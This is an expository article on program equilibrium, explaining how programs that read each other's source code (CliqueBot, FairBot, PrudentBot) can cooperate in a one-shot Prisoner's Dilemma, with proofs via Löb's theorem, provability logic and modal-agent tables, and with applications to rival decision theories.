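# Program equilibrium tournaments as a way to make decision theories precise

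## Games between programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other players' programs as input and then chooses a move. In a program tournament, many programs play one another in pairs, and the highest total score wins. Economists began to study program games in the 1980s to find out what players could achieve if they knew exactly how their opponents reasoned. Decision theorists later took up these games to make their own theories precise. They disagree about how to choose when someone else can predict the choice, and their rival theories (causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory) are mostly described only in words. To enter one of these theories in a tournament, someone has to write it as an algorithm, and it is then possible to prove what the algorithm does against a given opponent.

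### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Nearly all of this work uses one small game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Without the story, there are two players, Row and Column, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

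| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is one point better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

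The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that rational players should cooperate anyway. If both players are fully rational and face the same situation, they will reason alike and reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so a rational player should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s. The usual reply is that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, however similar the two players are.

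Because this dispute leads quickly into free will and backwards causation, Howard did not try to settle it directly but offered a model in which computer programs replace the people. The model does not require assuming that the programs are rational, and it lets a program check for similarity.

### Program games and program equilibrium

Take any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and call it the base game. In the program game built on it (some authors say "open-source game"), player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂. Write p₁(p₂) for the move that p₁ outputs when its input is the text of p₂. The programs play the base game once, with the moves p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and the submitters, the people or agents who chose the programs, collect the payoffs. If u₁ is player 1's payoff function in the base game, player 1 receives

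u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if neither submitter would gain by submitting a different program. For player 1 this means that, for every program q available to that player,

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)),

and the corresponding condition holds for player 2. A program equilibrium is therefore just a Nash equilibrium of the program game. What makes it different from an equilibrium of the base game is the last term, p₂(q). When Row switches moves in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's move stays as it was. When player 1 switches programs, p₂ has a new text to read and may respond with a different move.

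The definition needs a rule for programs that never finish running. The most natural program to write simulates the opponent and responds to its move. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever reaches a move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) suggests assigning a default move, such as defection, to programs that don't halt. Howard required an answer within a fixed time, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) allowed only programs without loops, which always halt.

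Two programs avoid the difficulty by ignoring their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since nothing that either submitter could enter would make the other DefectBot cooperate. A pair of CooperateBots is not, because either submitter could switch to DefectBot and get 3 in place of 2. So far, then, the program game has the same equilibrium as the base game. A slightly cleverer program changes that:

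```
CliqueBot
input: the opponent's source code X
if X is identical to my own source code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 2. If player 1 instead submits a program q with a different text, player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if q defects and 0 if q cooperates, both worse than 2. The same holds for player 2. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both programs cooperate, even though the game is played only once and neither player can retaliate later.

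CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate too.

A program can check whether another program's text is identical to its own by using a standard technique from logic. The technique is needed because any text stored for comparison would have to include the comparison itself. Howard's English version is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The reader tests a candidate text by checking that its first part matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the whole text passes. Howard also printed a working version in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines as data, and an END statement.

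Howard then imagined a tournament with five copies of the self-recognising program, which he called MIRROR, and five copies of a program that always defects. Each program plays each of the other nine once. A defector gets 1 point from every match, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. The MIRROR programs therefore beat the defectors, even though defection dominates in each match if the opponent's move is held fixed.

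### How often the idea was found

Several people arrived at CliqueBot independently. Howard credited the underlying idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads (a Gödel number encodes a program's whole text as one integer). In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) sought a theory of rational play that could handle, and even exploit, opponents who reason badly. He rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Others drew the cooperative conclusion from the model. Just before his paper went to print, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had already proved the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and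 Tennenholtz did so in 2004.

Tennenholtz came to the idea from computer science. John von Neumann had observed in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz was thinking of the software agents that were beginning to bid and trade for people on the Internet. AI systems have added to the reasons for studying such games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that program games could describe interactions between AI agents whose code is open to inspection, or even between language models, with the prompts as the programs.

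Tennenholtz also named the equilibrium and generalised the trick in a "folk theorem", game theorists' term for a result about which payoffs an equilibrium can sustain. He proved that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of expected payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least their minimax value. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible to what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst thing Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response then earns 1.

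The proof uses an extended version of CliqueBot. All players submit the same program text, which lists each player's target strategy and the punishment the others use to hold that player to the minimax value. Each program checks whether the others' texts match its own. If they do, it plays its part of the target. If player 3's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for player 3. The programs detect the deviation before anyone moves, whereas in repeated games, the familiar setting for folk theorems, punishment has to wait for a later round.

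The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, the payoffs above give Row an expected payoff of 1 − p + 2q and Column 1 − q + 2p. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the target is for Column to always cooperate and Row to cooperate half the time. Row then expects 2.5 and Column expects 1. This is also a program equilibrium, because Column would get at most 1 by deviating, even though Column does no better than under mutual defection. Access to source code makes cooperation possible, but it does not by itself select a fair outcome.

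### Why exact matching is fragile

CliqueBot cooperates with only one text. Howard already saw that inserting a few extra spaces in one line, and adjusting the stored copy to match, produces a new self-recognising program that defects against the old one. A population of such programs would split into types that cooperate only within their own type, over differences that have nothing to do with how anyone plays. In a 2026 interview by Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave an example in which even the logic is the same. One person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", and the two programs defect against each other. The equilibrium works only if the submitters have agreed on the exact text beforehand.

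Various people tried to loosen the test. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two otherwise different programs could recognise a shared "gene" for playing it. The economist Mikio Nakayama defined a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with itself and a class of similar programs. One could also give CliqueBot a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the reasoning to the person who compiles the list, since the program has no way to work out whether a stranger deserves cooperation. Their alternative is FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, however the opponent's code is written.

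### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Newcomb's problem raises a dispute similar to the one over superrationality, but with a single chooser. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but the agents who leave with the million are the ones who one-box.

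Each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be said to face a Newcomb problem in which the other player's cooperation plays the role of the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the correspondence using a payoff m for the opaque box and a smaller payoff t for the transparent one. Setting m to 2 and t to 1 gives exactly Howard's table, where a player gives up 1 by cooperating and receives 2 if the other player cooperates. The philosopher David Lewis made the connection well known, though Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways. What matters for the decision theories is whether the other player's move, or the predictor's forecast, tends to match one's own choice.

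Causal decision theory ranks acts by the expected value of their causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and the choice can't change that. If the box is full with probability x, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes for every value of x. The same reasoning leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Decision Theories*, a primer that the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire wrote for the forum LessWrong in 2012, notes that a causal agent defects against a copy of itself, even if it could prove that the two decisions will be identical.

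An evidential decision theorist treats a choice as evidence and judges it by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that choice. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent does the same at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let r be the probability that the other player makes the same move. Cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so the agent cooperates when r is greater than three quarters. The standard objection is the smoking lesion case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Choosing to smoke is then evidence of cancer, so an evidential agent seems bound to abstain, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer.

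Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who forecasts correctly has in effect worked out what the procedure outputs. The agent therefore treats its choice as settling the forecast too, and takes one box. For the same reason, it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. It defects against DefectBot, whose move has no connection with the agent's procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who enjoys smoking can smoke, because the lesion does not run or predict anyone's reasoning.

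An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory adopts the rule for acting on observations that looked best before it had observed anything, and keeps to it afterwards. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are glass, and that the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second one only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would leave the $1,000 in the first. An agent that sees the million and reasons from that fact can gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. An updateless agent compares rules in advance. The rule "leave the $1,000 if the million is there" leads to $1,000,000, and the rule "take both boxes" leads to an empty second box and $1,000. The updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even after it sees the million.

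### What a tournament offered

To compare two acts, an agent must consider what would happen if it did something it will not in fact do, and none of these definitions specifies how. A deterministic program's output on a given input is as fixed as the sum of two numbers, so it is unclear what "if this program cooperated" means for a program that defects. Even sympathetic accounts passed over this difficulty. A comment below LaVictoire's primer describes updateless decision theory as relying on an unspecified "math intuition module" to judge what follows from a decision.

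In a program game, a program can predict its opponent by reading the opponent's code and working out what it does, so no mysterious predictor is needed. Howard had already built a small Newcomb problem this way, in which a program on a fast computer runs its slower opponent to the end and then copies the opponent's move. The slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it does worse if it follows the dominance argument for defecting. No one has to stipulate that the prediction is accurate, because the fast program computes the slow program's move.

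Barasz and colleagues describe the central problem as a question about counterfactuals, "what would they do if I did this", and propose to answer it with provability logic. The answer then depends on which statements about the two programs have proofs, so anyone can check it. LaVictoire's earlier primer says that an agent using a better theory than causal decision theory should take one box in Newcomb's problem, win cooperation from some opponents that would defect against a causal agent, never cooperate with a defector and, arguably, defect against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Most of these conditions concern how a program plays, and the primer goes on to describe an imagined tournament between programs for the different theories.

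CliqueBot shows that a program can get good results in such a tournament without comparing outcomes. It cooperates with its copy, defects against CooperateBot and is unexploitable, so it meets all the demands about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But as Filan remarked to Oesterheld, its rule is hard-coded. CliqueBot is also a poor opponent for testing decision theories, because it defects against every other program, however well that program reasons. A useful test needs opponents that respond to what a program does rather than to its text, and that can still reach a decision when the program is trying to predict them.

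## How FairBot cooperates by searching for a proof

A program that simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move responds to the opponent's behavior rather than its source code, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that this approach would work if one player submitted such a program openly and the other chose a program after seeing it, since the second player would do best by cooperating.

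Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge proposed a method that skips the simulation and looks for "fixed points", pairs of moves in which each program's move is the one its rule requires given the other's. If each program copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points. Barasz and colleagues object that many matches have several fixed points or none, so the method does not give a program a definite move. FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent's move instead of running the opponent. A theorem of mathematical logic shows that two such searches avoid the circularity of two programs simulating each other.

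### Peano Arithmetic and the box

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. PA can express statements about programs because a program's text corresponds to a number, called its Gödel number, and the steps of a computation correspond to arithmetic on such numbers. "Program X cooperates when its input is program Y", written X(Y) = C, is therefore a statement about numbers that may be provable in PA.

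A proof is also a finite text, and an algorithm can check whether each line follows from the axioms and the lines before it. PA can therefore express the statement "some number encodes a valid proof of A", which is usually abbreviated □A and read "box A" or "A is provable". □A is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ A is a statement made from outside PA, saying that PA does prove A.

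The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions on the box that the logician Martin Löb formulated:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
3. PA proves □A → □□A. If A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The list does not include □A → A, "if A is provable, then A is true". Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, but PA cannot prove □A → A for every sentence A. If A is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that claim unless it is inconsistent.

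This gap matters for programs that act on proofs. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described one in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). It cooperates if it finds a proof that its move will be the same as its opponent's. Slepnev argued that it defects against an opponent that always defects, because it would cooperate only if it had proved that the two moves match, which would be false, and its proof checker is correct. A reader objected that the program could find this argument too, which would prove that both programs defect and so make it cooperate. Slepnev replied that the program can't use the argument, because it can neither assume nor prove that its own checker is correct.

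### How a program can refer to itself

FairBot's decision depends on how its opponent responds to FairBot, so its code has to refer to itself. Howard's self-recognising program did this by containing a quoted copy of its own instructions. Programmers call this technique quining, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can be written as though it already had its own complete text. Slepnev explains in *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012) that a phrase like "let A be a program that searches for a proof that A returns 1" is therefore a legitimate definition, even though A appears inside it.

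The diagonal lemma lets sentences refer to themselves, as quining does for programs. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own Gödel number has that property. In a real tournament, the organiser could make quining unnecessary by giving each program its own code as a second input, as a commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests.

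### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's 2010 post opens with a puzzle about a program that checks every proof up to some enormous length. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and returns 0 otherwise. Both answers seem consistent. If there is such a proof, the program returns 1, as proved. If there is none, it returns 0, which contradicts no proof.

The logician Leon Henkin had asked a similar question in 1952 about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb answered it three years later with a general theorem:

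**If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.**

PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. Henkin's sentence is constructed so that PA can prove this conditional for it, so PA also proves the sentence. For the same reason, Slepnev's program returns 1 if its limit on proof length is high enough.

The proof below, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that PA proves □S → S. It uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

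| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → S) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → S) | step 1, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □S) | step 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 5 | □L → □S | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → S | step 5 and the assumption |
| 7 | L | steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □L | step 7, condition 1 |
| 9 | S | steps 6 and 8 |

The argument uses the assumption only at step 6. The earlier steps show that if L is provable, then S is provable. Combined with the assumption that S holds if it is provable, this gives "if L is provable, then S". That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and S follows.

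### FairBot against FairBot

```
FairBot
input: the opponent's source code X
search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that X(FairBot) = C
if there is one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

A runnable version of FairBot needs a limit on the length of the proofs it searches, since otherwise a failed search would never end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this limit in their own proofs by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic. FairBot cooperates with X if the formula is true of X and defects if it is false.

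FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and whatever a sound system proves is true. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would cooperate with everyone.

Suppose FairBot plays against an exact copy of itself, and let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, S is true if PA proves S. PA can prove this implication, □S → S, from FairBot's code. Löb's theorem then applies directly, so PA also proves S.

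Barasz and colleagues prefer a longer proof because it does not depend on the two programs being the same. Suppose FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ are differently written versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A.

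| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) and (□B → A) | the two programs' code |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | line 4 and Löb's theorem |

Line 4 has the form Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of S. By line 5, PA proves both statements. FairBot₁ therefore finds a proof of B, FairBot₂ finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

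A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. With Howard's payoffs, each submitter gets 2, and the only way to get 3 is to defect against a program that cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no replacement program can do better than 2.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev and reproduce the proof with permission. In 2010, after four days of studying the subject, Slepnev warned readers that the argument was probably wrong or incomplete. Forum members then checked it.

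### Why the programs don't settle on defection

Until we know which proofs exist, mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. If neither program found a proof that the other cooperates, both would defect, and both would have run correctly. Trying to prove defection in the same way shows where the argument fails.

Line 1 would have to state that if PA proves "FairBot₁ defects", then FairBot₂ defects. But FairBot₂ defects only when there is no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, and a proof that FairBot₁ defects rules out such a proof only if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the new line 1 is not a theorem of PA, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. Barasz and colleagues say that a "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof, and PA can use that proof to verify that the search succeeded. To verify that FairBot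 defects, PA would have to prove that the search fails, which would require proving its own consistency.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld illustrated this to Filan with a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same proof, with the moves exchanged, shows that two such programs defect against each other. Filan compared the proof search to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which one should set up to produce the good outcome. FairBot therefore cooperates partly because its designer made cooperation the move that needs a proof and defection the default.

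The exact statement that the program tries to prove matters less. Slepnev's program looked for a proof that the two moves are equal, and Oesterheld described one that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld's version is easier to follow against a copy, because the two halves of the implication are then the same statement, but it makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent. If PA proves the implication, the program cooperates, PA can prove that it does, and so PA can also prove that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, a proof that the opponent cooperates immediately gives a proof of the implication. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that Slepnev's condition and a third, proposed by the researcher James Payor, are also equivalent to FairBot's.

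### What makes the cooperation robust

Barasz and colleagues use "robust" to mean that cooperation does not require the two programs to have identical code. An extra space or a reversed "if" does not change what PA can prove about a FairBot's move, so the argument still holds. The programs can even be written in different programming languages.

Robustness to minor changes is hard to define precisely. Slepnev first considered calling a change minor if it leaves a program's move against every opponent the same, but found that CliqueBot is just as robust as FairBot by this standard. Adding a space to a CliqueBot changes which text it accepts, and therefore how it behaves, so the change doesn't count as minor. Slepnev instead described a set of programs by two properties. A program in the set never cooperates with a defector, and there is a reasonably short proof that it cooperates with any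 opponent whenever a search of a certain length can show that the two moves will match. Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, however they are written. There is still no accepted general definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference found it strange that researchers in this area argue for robustness without including it in the definition of the equilibrium.

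The programs don't have to use the same formal system either. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that Löb's theorem holds in some shared system, that both programs' systems prove everything the shared system proves, and that the shared system can prove that they do. The two programs' systems can even contradict each other. For example, one FairBot might use PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and another PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Each can find every proof in plain PA, so the five lines above still hold in PA, and the two programs cooperate.

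FairBot can achieve cooperation without a sound proof system, but it needs one to be unexploitable. For example, an opponent might be written to cooperate if PA is inconsistent and defect otherwise. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent" can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and is exploited.

### Should a program cooperate with CooperateBot?

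FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can easily prove that a program that always cooperates will cooperate. FairBot's submitter gets 2 but could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and designed PrudentBot, a stricter relative of FairBot, to correct it.

Barasz and colleagues think that many people see virtue in repaying CooperateBot's blind trust because they picture it as a person. Their counterexample is a cold. You have caught one and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could in principle mutate and make you so ill that you went to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. To cooperate in return, you would have to go out and spread it, which nobody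 thinks they owe the virus. LaVictoire, announcing the paper on LessWrong in 2013, added that any natural process that doesn't predict your actions behaves like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

The argument has two acknowledged limits. If a virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, negotiating with it might make sense. And if you care about the other party's welfare, you may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, in which case the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the argument is not a reason to take advantage of trusting people whose welfare matters to you.

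Oesterheld gave Filan a reason for hesitating other than kindness. A program in a tournament, unlike a virus, has an author who may have chosen it strategically. Suppose the author picks at random from a series of programs, each equally likely. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating with CooperateBot loses you 1 point if you have met CooperateBot, but gains you 2 if you have met the second program. You therefore do best to cooperate with every program in the series except the last.

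Filan was not persuaded that this should guide a program's behaviour in general, because most things in the world, like water bottles, don't act strategically, and some people who enter tournaments write bad programs. Oesterheld largely agreed about tournaments, guessing that perhaps 30 per cent of entries do nothing useful, while very few authors would submit such a series. If that guess is right, defecting against CooperateBot is the better bet, though it would be a worse bet if the opponent's author was known to study program equilibrium.

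Oesterheld also compared FairBot to tit-for-tat, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat cooperates with unconditional cooperators too, and most people still think it reasonable. But a player in a repeated game can defect once to see whether the opponent reacts. In a single match, a program must work out from the opponent's code whether the opponent would cooperate even if the program defected, and FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation does not determine this.

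## Modal agents and how their matches are computed

A program can learn how its opponent treats defectors by working out the opponent's move against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to make this check. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

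PrudentBot's move in one match therefore depends on the opponent's move in another, and proving every outcome by hand soon becomes tedious. Barasz and colleagues defined a class of programs, called modal agents, whose match results anyone can find by filling in a small table.

### Modal agents and their rank

Write FB(X) for the statement "FairBot cooperates with X", and use the same notation for other programs. FairBot's rule then becomes a single formula:

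FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

Let ⊤ stand for a statement that is always true and ⊥ for a contradiction. CooperateBot is then defined by CB(X) ↔ ⊤, and DefectBot by DB(X) ↔ ⊥.

A modal agent is any program with a rule of this kind. Its formula can use "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and the box. It can mention the opponent's move against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

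X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every statement about Z in φ must be inside a box, so a modal agent can respond to what is provable about its opponent's move, but not directly to the move. Without this restriction, one program could have the rule "cooperate if my opponent cooperates" and the other "cooperate if my opponent defects", and no pair of moves would satisfy both rules.

The rank of a modal agent measures how far its definition relies on other agents. An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions only the opponent's move against the agent itself, as with CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. An agent has rank k if the other agents in its formula all have ranks below k. PrudentBot refers to DefectBot, so it has rank 1. Since ranks are whole numbers and each agent refers only to agents of lower rank, the chain of references always ends.

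### Why every match has exactly one outcome

When two modal agents meet, each one's formula mentions the other's move. In ordinary logic, circular definitions like this can have more than one solution or none. For example, p ↔ p allows p to be either true or false, while p ↔ ¬p allows neither. The boxes in the agents' formulas rule out both problems, for reasons that come from provability logic.

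Logicians call this logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. It consists of ordinary propositional logic, the first two of Löb's conditions on the box, and Löb's theorem as the axiom □(□A → A) → □A. Löb's third condition follows from these. A formula of GL has letters such as p and q where a sentence of PA would have particular claims about numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. GL therefore contains everything that PA can prove about its own provability in this limited vocabulary. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, but no algorithm can do the same for PA.

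De Jongh and Sambin independently proved the main result about GL, the fixed-point theorem, in 1975. If p occurs in a formula A(p) only inside boxes, then there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to B. For example, p ↔ ¬□p defines a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, like the one Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem. Its fixed point is ¬□⊥, which means that PA does not prove a contradiction.

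To apply the theorem to a match between X and Y, Barasz and colleagues let p stand for "X cooperates with Y". Y's formula gives Y's move in terms of p, and substituting it into X's formula defines p in terms of p alone, with p appearing only inside boxes. If the formulas also mention lower-ranked agents, the matches with those agents have to be solved first. The theorem then gives a formula containing only ⊤, ⊥, connectives and boxes, and PA proves that X cooperates if and only if this formula is true. The outcome depends only on the two agents' formulas, not on how their code is written.

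### Computing a match with a table

There is a way to find the outcome without constructing the fixed point. Imagine a series of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each formula is true or false at each world, and the ordinary connectives work as usual. The box has one rule:

**□φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world below n.**

There are no worlds below 0, so every boxed formula is true at world 0, even □⊥. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0.

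We compute a match by filling in a table of both programs' moves, with one row per world, starting at world 0 and working upwards. Every statement about an opponent is inside a box, so each row depends only on the rows before it. This removes the circularity and leaves only one way to complete the table.

For FairBot against itself, the formula is FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB). At world 0, □FB(FB) is true, so FairBot cooperates. Because it cooperates at world 0, □FB(FB) is also true at world 1, so it cooperates there too, and likewise at every later world. By the same induction, if □S → S holds at every world, then so does S, which is Löb's theorem. Against DefectBot, the formula is FB(DB) ↔ □⊥. Since □⊥ is true only at world 0, FairBot defects at every later world.

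| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | C | D |
| all later worlds | C | D |

The actual move is the one on which the column settles. FairBot cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot.

The early rows describe situations in which PA or a slightly stronger system is inconsistent. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 be PA+1 plus "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. At world 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, which is why FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. Barasz and colleagues judge matches on the assumption that all these systems are consistent. No numbered world fits that assumption, so the result of a match is the value that persists as the world number grows.

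The table also shows what each system can prove about the match. PA proves that a program cooperates if its column contains C at every world, and PA+n proves it if the column contains C from world n onwards. The same goes for defection. For example, PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot, because FairBot's column contains C at world 0.

Every modal agent's column eventually settles. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a short proof. If □φ is false at some world, then φ is false at a lower one. That lower world is also below every higher world, so □φ is false at those worlds too. A boxed formula can therefore change only once, from true to false. A modal agent's move depends on a finite number of boxed formulas, so it can change only a finite number of times.

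If each boxed formula in the match has its own column, each row determines the next, because a box is true at the next world if both it and the formula inside it are true at the current one. The calculation can therefore stop once two successive rows agree, since all later rows will be the same. With b boxed formulas, this happens by world b at the latest. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that calculates matches between modal agents, and the team used it to check their results. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the program, which doesn't have to search for proofs, as efficient.

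The method also works for rules that seem to contradict each other. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an entry in an online collection of mathematical explanations, includes a match between FairBot and a contrarian program that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates. With the boxes removed, FairBot would copy the contrarian's move while the contrarian did the opposite of FairBot's, which is impossible. With the boxes, the match has a definite result:

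| World | FairBot | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | C |
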